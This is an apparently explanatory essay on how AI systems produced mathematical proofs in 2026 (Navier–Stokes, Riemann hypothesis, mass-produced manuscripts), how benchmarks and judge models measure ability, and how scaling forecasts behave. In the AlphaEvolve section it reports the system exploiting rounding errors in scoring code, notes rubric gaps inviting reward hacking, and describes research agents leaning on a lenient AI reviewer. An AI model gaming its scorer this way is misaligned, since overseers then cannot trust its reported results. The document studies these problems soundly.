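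A model could also reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it. Lean would accept that proof too, so formal checking does not establish novelty, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes. A literature search can show that a result is old but can't fully prove that it is new. Novelty is easier to establish for famous problems, because a published solution is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

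The hardest question to settle is who deserves credit for a result. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The *New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. A finding can be correct and previously unpublished even if its main idea came from the person writing the prompts. Outsiders can judge where the idea came from only if they see the prompts and the record of what the model did with them.

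### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, which can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by the density), ν its viscosity and f an outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

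On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, produced by an unreleased model, that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's velocity become infinite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. It is easy to choose a velocity that becomes infinite and solve the Navier–Stokes equations for the force that would produce it, but that force will usually become infinite too. The difficulty is to choose the motion so that the other terms in the equations grow without limit and still cancel, leaving a smooth force.

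The official problem allows such a force in a disproof. Most experts leave it out when they state the problem because they have assumed it makes no difference. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* says that some may therefore see the solution as a loophole, and that it isn't clear whether the method could work without the force.

The model's proof passed a Lean check, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean check doesn't show that the proof in the paper is correct.

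The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of using the force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year extending it with the help of language models. In August they reached a singularity for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI says it began work on September 1 after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later connected these rumours with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the forcing approach after learning of their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public.

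OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem to groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages. After about 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem without a force, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They used another program to collect each group's most useful ideas and shared these with the other groups. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote the proof, but people decided where to search and which findings to share.

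Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars on finding it. Even a rumour of a solution, though it contains no mathematics, suggests that the search is worth the cost.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Most of the results are general proofs. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases.

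The most prominent claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to some problems, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists both, along with a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

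About 42% of the results have Lean proofs. This figure seems to count manuscripts rather than families, since Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports it as 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Coverage is also uneven. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

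OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

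The number of attempts makes such errors more likely. If the model had produced a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems missing from the collection, and review had let through 1% of them, about 36 wrong proofs would have been published. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this risk, but more than half of the manuscripts don't have one. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

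One of the best-known unformalised claims is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that nobody had verified it as of late November. Dong-ryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the result simplifies, said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. This result and the one on the Riemann hypothesis were exceptions to the fixed procedure that OpenAI says it used for most of the collection.

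Only ten of the results come with their prompts, so outsiders can say little about how much people contributed. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, suggesting that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the work itself, but it could also have chosen questions it was able to answer.

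People may still notice things that the model missed or did not mention. In December, researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found that an OpenAI model's proof also solved a harder problem than the one it had been set, about the minimum size of logical circuits. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays *New Scientist*'s account of the discovery.

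OpenAI claimed three more major results on October 26. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is an assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that this proof is correct before releasing it, and the proof can't count as evidence until others can read it.

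### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest case came on November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

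Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no human-readable proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis and proved it. They ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider awarding its prize until at least two years after a qualifying publication.

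This also settles whether OpenAI's partial result is true, whatever the quality of its proof. That result states that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the relevant zeros at real part exactly 1/2.

Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks. He started from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its steps doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a replacement, a chain of transformations, while Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also says Claude far outpaced him towards the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

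This account comes only from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, but he is unlikely to have supplied steps that he doesn't yet understand. Much of the proof's foundation still came from earlier work by people, and Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics. The case is good evidence that a model can contribute essential new steps to a proof, but not that the model would have found this proof without a mathematician to choose the approach.

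### Programs improved by search

For code, the clearest examples come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a working program and a function that scores its output. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each new version. It saves the better versions and draws examples from them for the next prompt. This loop can run for thousands of versions.

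One task was to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra.

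Whether that was a record depends on which methods are counted. Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it assumes that *ab* equals *ba* for all the entries. This is true of numbers but not generally of matrices, so his method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied to a large matrix by treating its blocks as entries, which is where removing a multiplication matters most.

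Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring functions, but the search produced the winning constructions. The results are narrower than a proof of a conjecture, because the method needs a score that shows when one attempt is slightly better than another.

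The scoring function is also where the method is most likely to fail. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, such as rounding errors, instead of finding a better construction. They had to write stricter scoring code to prevent this.

### Why benchmark scores are weaker evidence

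Most claims about models' abilities rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatically marked answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, contains research-level problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. But the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would include no new results. The score is instead evidence that a model can match or beat specialists at solving hard problems.

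Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set instead consists of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) within the fixed budget, and the reported total across all attempts is five. The gap between 97.6% and 3% for the same model is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to solve problems that nobody has solved, because problems that people have failed to solve for decades may be unusually hard in other ways. An answer to an open problem also needs a literature search before it counts as new, as the mistake about GPT-5 showed.

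In programming, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. People had already fixed all of these bugs, and their fixes are on the web. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so part of a high score may reflect memory. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which can make scores too low. We can't tell from a score alone whether it overstates or understates a model's ability.

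Even a benchmark without these faults would measure whether a model can do what some programmer has already done. A new algorithm that measurably improves on every published one, such as AlphaEvolve's, is better evidence that a model can go beyond human text.

### What the training contributed

OpenAI has not published the training data, size or training method of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. It says only that training began on August 28 and that its agents switched to a further trained version during the work. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the Riemann announcement did not name the version of Claude. Training on checked answers would suit mathematics well, and a further trained version may have helped, but neither announcement includes a comparison that separates the effect of RLVR from that of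 better pretraining data.

Some of the success came from computation done while the models worked on the problems. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. The average result in the October collection took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes effort was thousands of times larger. Its success may have depended heavily on the scale of the search, while most of the October results depended more on what the model could do in a few hours.

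The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to published work that the model might not have learned in training. Private data may also have contributed, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products for their research. OpenAI says de-identified data from this use is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. It also says the proofs differ significantly.

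AlphaEvolve is easier to interpret because, unlike AlphaProof, it did not train its language models further during the search. Whatever it found beyond their usual output came from repeated attempts and the scoring function. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on two tasks and got worse results, including when they used only a small language model.

To measure what training added to the 2026 proofs, a developer would have to give the model the same problems, tools and computing budget before and after each stage of training, and publish the failures along with the successes. No company has done this for an open problem of comparable importance.

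## How far the gains reach beyond checkable tasks

A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but not whether a diagnosis is well explained, a story is moving or a research question is worth asking. Training on checkable problems might still improve a model's work on these tasks if it teaches methods that carry over, such as splitting a problem into steps. If it doesn't, developers need another way to judge the model's answers.

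Most tests of whether gains carry over to other tasks also have answer keys. If a model trained on mathematics does better on a multiple-choice science exam, it has improved in another subject, but it may not have improved at work that no program can mark.

### Code in pretraining

Developers include code in pretraining even for models that aren't meant for programming. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether code improves performance on other tasks. They trained two models with 470 million parameters, one on text alone and the other on equal parts text and code, followed by mostly text. The model trained with code scored 8.2% higher on natural-language reasoning and about 4% higher on factual questions. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would become about 54. On 200 open-ended requests unrelated to programming, a language model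 acting as judge preferred the answers of code-trained models by 6.6 points.

Compared with training on text alone, a training mixture that was one-quarter code raised reasoning scores by 3.4% and lowered factual knowledge scores by 3.4%. When code made up three-quarters of the mixture, factual knowledge scores fell by 31%.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compares models trained with and without code, using a collection of 10 trillion tokens and keeping the total amount of training the same. The model trained with code scored 14% lower on mathematics. The difference was negligible on grade-school problems but 47% on olympiad problems.

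The two teams defined code differently. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, and both their models were still trained on notebooks and web pages that mix code with explanation. Aryabumi and colleagues' text-only model was trained on neither. The explanations around the code may therefore have produced much of the earlier gain. Consistent with this, reasoning improved by 6.3% when Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of the code with bug discussions, forum threads and notebooks. But it improved by 9% when they replaced 10% of the code with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had passed formal checks, so clean code may help too.

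When Zhao and colleagues removed code from the training data, they replaced it with more data from the other subjects, including mathematics. Their code-free model was therefore trained on more mathematics, which could explain part of its lead. The experiment is good evidence about how to divide a fixed number of training tokens among subjects, but not that training on code damages reasoning.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), billion-parameter models trained on more code did worse on two tests of physical common sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat better on a test of social reasoning (0.51). One plausible reason is that code rarely describes physical objects. The comparison covers only nine data mixtures, with code shares from 25% to 45%.

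### Reasoning training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained on the same mathematics questions by different methods. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B (distillation), and another received a reward for each correct answer (reinforcement learning). The table gives average scores in percent. "Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning, and the last column covers conversation, following instructions, common sense about time and spotting invented claims.

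| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Distillation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Distillation more than halved the score on non-reasoning tasks, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues found that distillation moved the model's token probabilities much further from the base model's than reinforcement learning did, even on unrelated tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so the training is less likely to change how it writes about other subjects.

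Later experiments suggest that the method matters less than earlier results implied. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model by distillation and got similarly weak results after one pass over the data. After eight passes, the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44% to 63%, and its instruction-following score from 64% to 69%. It was also more likely to answer harmful requests.

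Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance, which is that reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each problem and distillation on one correct solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, distillation did as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. A reward for correct answers does not supply facts that the model lacks, and distillation can do better on general science questions, according to *DeReason* (2026), which compares the methods on the same problems.

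Some of the apparent transfer comes from learning to give answers in the expected format. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score on twelve general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Three of the tests account for about eight of those ten points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, about the same as guessing, and the trained model scored 45.7%. A model is unlikely to learn that much law and biology from mathematics problems. The base model could probably already answer many of the questions but did not put its answers where the marking program checked for them.

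*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples to theorems raised a model's MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%, but the base model had mostly failed to follow the required answer format. A grade-school test gives a cleaner estimate of the gain because the base model already followed its format. The score on that test rose only from 83% to 88%, and distillation did not improve it.

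If format explains much of the transfer, models that already answer in the right format should gain less. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports one result consistent with this. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics lowered scores on general tests for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions.

These tests still have answer keys. For open-ended requests, Ren and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Distillation on mathematics raised the average score from 0.53 to 1.42. When they deleted the chains of thought and trained only on the final write-ups, the score rose to 2.11, although performance on mathematics improved much less. The gain on open-ended requests may therefore come from copying the larger model's clear presentation rather than from better reasoning.

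*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies the training questions and the reward separately, whereas most studies change them together. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. But with a verifier as the reward, open-ended answers soon stopped improving, whatever questions the model trained on. They improved further only with a reward model, and most when the training questions were open-ended too. The experiments used small models and short answers, but they suggest that developers can't rely on training in mathematics to improve a model's essays or advice.

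### What can replace a verifier

Developers already combine rewards from programs with rewards from judge models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, was trained with programs that check code and logic, and with a judge model for tasks without a checkable answer, which compares each answer with a fixed reference. Adding judged tasks need not weaken a model's reasoning. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), training mainly on writing, instructions and decisions changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores on three reasoning tests by less than one point each. In *Vero* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, reinforcement learning without open-ended requests made the model worse at conversation. When training included those requests and a judge, the model scored 70.6, compared with 64.8 for its base model.

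A judge is more consistent if it follows expert grading criteria, or a rubric. Suppose a 58-year-old writes that he has had chest pain since the morning. A doctor's rubric gives five points for telling him to call an ambulance, three for asking about other symptoms and two for plain language, and takes off four for confidently naming a cause. The model writes three answers:

- Answer A tells him in plain language to call an ambulance, and scores 7.
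- Answer B does the same, asks about other symptoms and suggests borrowing a relative's heart tablets. It scores 10.
- Answer C tells him in plain language that he has strained a muscle, and scores −2.

The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of +0.39, +0.98 and −1.37. Training makes B's wording more probable. That includes the dangerous suggestion about the tablets, because the doctor did not think to forbid it.

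Now suppose a better model can recognise from the man's description that an artery may have torn. Its answer names this cause firmly, with the right questions and advice to call an ambulance. The judge can't recognise the signs of a torn artery, so it takes off four points for naming a cause, and the answer scores 6. A cardiologist might think it the best of the four, but training would favour A and B over it. The doctor's foresight in writing the rubric and the judge's ability to apply it now set the ceiling here, rather than the human-text distribution.

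*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has a real example of such a blind spot. Researchers trained a model to write like experts, using a judge with a rubric. The model's sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons drifted away from those of human writers. Adding simple programs that checked these features brought them back towards the human pattern without affecting the rubric reward. The judge had been indifferent to a change that many readers would notice. (Such gaps also invite reward hacking.)

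Another approach is to turn open-ended training data into multiple-choice questions, as in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025). A program can then mark the model's choice, but someone still has to decide which option is right.

Some researchers do without labels altogether. A majority vote can't supply the reward for essays, since no two are the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of the model's reasoning instead. Their program groups the sentences of a chain of thought into types, such as planning or calculating, and links two types when one directly follows the other. The reward is

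C/2 + 1/(1 + L),

where C measures how often the types linked to a given type are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links between two types. If a model plans, calculates and checks in a straight line, C is 0 and L is 4/3, so the reward is 0.43. If it goes back to planning after checking, all three types are linked and the reward is 1. Whether the answer is right makes no difference.

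With this reward, Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5 to 72.2, compared with 71.7 when the reward depended on correct answers. Its score on a test of open-ended requests rose by over 30%. Since the reward contains no information about the subject, training probably brought out abilities that the model already had. Bad advice would also receive the same reward as good advice if the argument for it were equally well organised.

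### Judging is easier than writing

A model may exceed the abilities of the grader used to train it. Cunningham's point about tacit knowledge implies that people can often judge writing they couldn't produce.

Suppose a model writes a good story 20% of the time, and a judge comparing a good story with a bad one picks the good one 70% of the time. The model writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the model learns to write like the stories picked. If *p* is the current share of good stories, the next share is

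*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.7.

The first term covers pairs in which both stories are good, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of good stories rises from 20% to 26% after one round and passes 90% after nine, even though the judge is wrong about 30% of mixed pairs. The judge could be the same model that wrote only one good story in five at the start.

As with checks on synthetic text, a judge's random mistakes do less harm than biased ones. A judge that rated bad stories with ornate language above better ones would train the model to write that way. The model also stops improving once the judge can't detect differences in quality among its stories, even if they are good but not great.

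*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the idea to creative writing, rewarding a model based on comparisons between pairs of answers. People preferred the trained model's writing to its base model's 70.5% of the time, though training used neither human preferences nor a stronger model. The method also improved results on HealthBench, a medical test, by 14.6%, more than rubrics written for each question did. Larger models gained more. This is strong evidence that a model can improve on its own writing by judging it, but the study did not compare the model's writing with that of good human writers.

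In weak-to-strong training, a capable model trains on labels from a less capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Like the chess models, the stronger model can do better than its labels if their errors are random, but it may learn errors that follow a pattern.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI agents looked for better ways to do this. The agents reportedly outperformed a limited human comparison. However, they could use the stronger model's test scores to check whether each change had worked. People supervising a model on questions without known answers would have no such scores.

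### Two research questions without a verifier

Kirgis and colleagues' own experiment removed that advantage. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble its earlier data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to GPUs and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

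The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The separate marks varied more. The personas paper earned 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 for clarity. The original researchers thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own first attempts. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and wrote up the failures. After a few measures failed to detect the change in the data, one agent concluded that no such measure could work.

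Another copy of the model graded the agents' papers throughout, seeing only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the authors later raised, but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, although each had more than half of its model-use budget left.

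Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this gap between judging and doing could drive rapid progress, because a reliable reviewer could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether their reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Their reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents relied too heavily on its opinion.

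Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way, but developers have released stronger models since. The experiment also did not test whether training could fix the problem. To find out, a developer would need a reviewer that can tell a good paper from a mediocre one, and would have to test that reviewer on both kinds.

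## Whether the gains can be predicted

Developers use small training runs to try to predict what a large, expensive one will achieve. They may want to predict a model's loss on a text, which is its average penalty for next-token predictions, or its score on a task such as a mathematics exam. Governments and employers usually care more about when models will be able to do a particular job. An accurate forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the score, and forecasting a date requires further assumptions.

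### How a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden jump

Suppose a question has a single correct answer, 20 tokens long. If the model's loss on that answer averages L bits per token, its chance of writing the whole answer is 2^(−20L). Suppose also that every tenfold increase in training compute lowers L by 0.1 bits.

| Training compute | Loss (bits per token) | Chance of a typical token | Chance of the whole answer |
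|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 81% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 87% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 93% | 25% |

The loss falls by the same amount each time, but the chance of a complete answer quadruples. On a test of 100 such questions, the two weakest models would most likely score zero and the strongest about 25. Someone who tracked only this score would see almost no change for a long time and then see an ability appear, whereas giving credit for each correct token would show a gradual rise from 71% to 93%.

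In this example the loss is enough to predict the jump. Performance on real questions is harder to forecast, because they often have many acceptable answers and a model may write pages of reasoning before answering. Changing the scoring method smooths out some sudden improvements but not all.

Small errors in estimating the loss also cause large errors in predicted dates. If training budgets grow fourfold a year, a model that needs ten times more compute than expected arrives about 20 months late. In the table, a loss error of 0.1 bits is enough to cause that delay.

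### Pretraining

Forecasts of pretraining loss have the best record. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the most widely used formula is still the one that Roberts and colleagues extended to cover rewrites.

Such forecasts seem to stay accurate when the training data includes synthetic text. The extended law's forecast for a large model trained partly on rewrites was off by only 1.1%. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* also found regular scaling curves for synthetic mathematics text. Performance peaked after a trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, while a model with 3 billion needed four trillion.

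Task scores are much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether each score followed a simple function of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other tasks, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

Better measurement might raise that share. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in one study whose models all had similar losses, but showed one in another study that covered a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study and improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Researchers who find a regular trend in one set-up therefore still have to check whether it holds in another.

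Changing the training data causes a more serious problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that models pretrained on the same data have about the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size and architecture. When the data differs, which dataset looks better can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of questions about a passage. RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on program code.

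Adding synthetic text changes the training data, so an old relationship between loss and score may no longer hold. For example, the law for rewrites predicted the loss well but would have been little help in predicting scores on questions, which rewrites barely improved.

### Fitted curves for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, researchers usually forecast the share of problems that a model solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve:

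R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the average share of correct attempts after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the amount of training needed for half of the eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With a B of 1.7, about the value for their largest run, the model has made 2% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

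In that run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours because early results can be erratic. This fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. The difference is within the noise, since the fitted ceilings of three repeated runs had varied by up to 1.5 points either way. A larger model also stayed close to its curve when they extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

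The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the kind of curve that works for pretraining loss, fitted the same first half of the run but implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500 lowered the power law's ceiling from 100% to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

The ceiling also depends on details of the training. In one comparison, calculating the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods led early and then fell behind, and the baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The curve can therefore predict the effect of more training with a stable method, but not the results of a better one.

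Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on problems held out from the training collection, so the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When they trained with small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to predict results for a larger model as well as for longer training. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on mathematics and found that each tenfold increase in compute cut the share of failed problems by about the same proportion. A formula fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. However, the models gained little on code and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

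If Tan and colleagues' formula held indefinitely, enough training would remove every error, whereas Khatri and colleagues' S-curve levels off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, help explain how both curves can fit. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps and fitted its scores with both the S-curve and a straight line on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over those 200 steps, the two were often nearly impossible to tell apart.

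They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The straight line was more accurate for a model trained only on mathematics, but it predicted too much improvement for a model trained on mathematics and code, where the S-curve was more accurate. Both models' mathematics scores stayed close to the forecasts, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited stretch. A good fit over a short stretch therefore doesn't show how near the ceiling is.

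Pretraining loss can help predict the result of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct, as in the 20-token example. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the compute for reinforcement learning increased. Pretraining loss was a weaker predictor of scores before reinforcement learning.

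The models also improved faster during reinforcement learning if they had seen more games in pretraining. Shen and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

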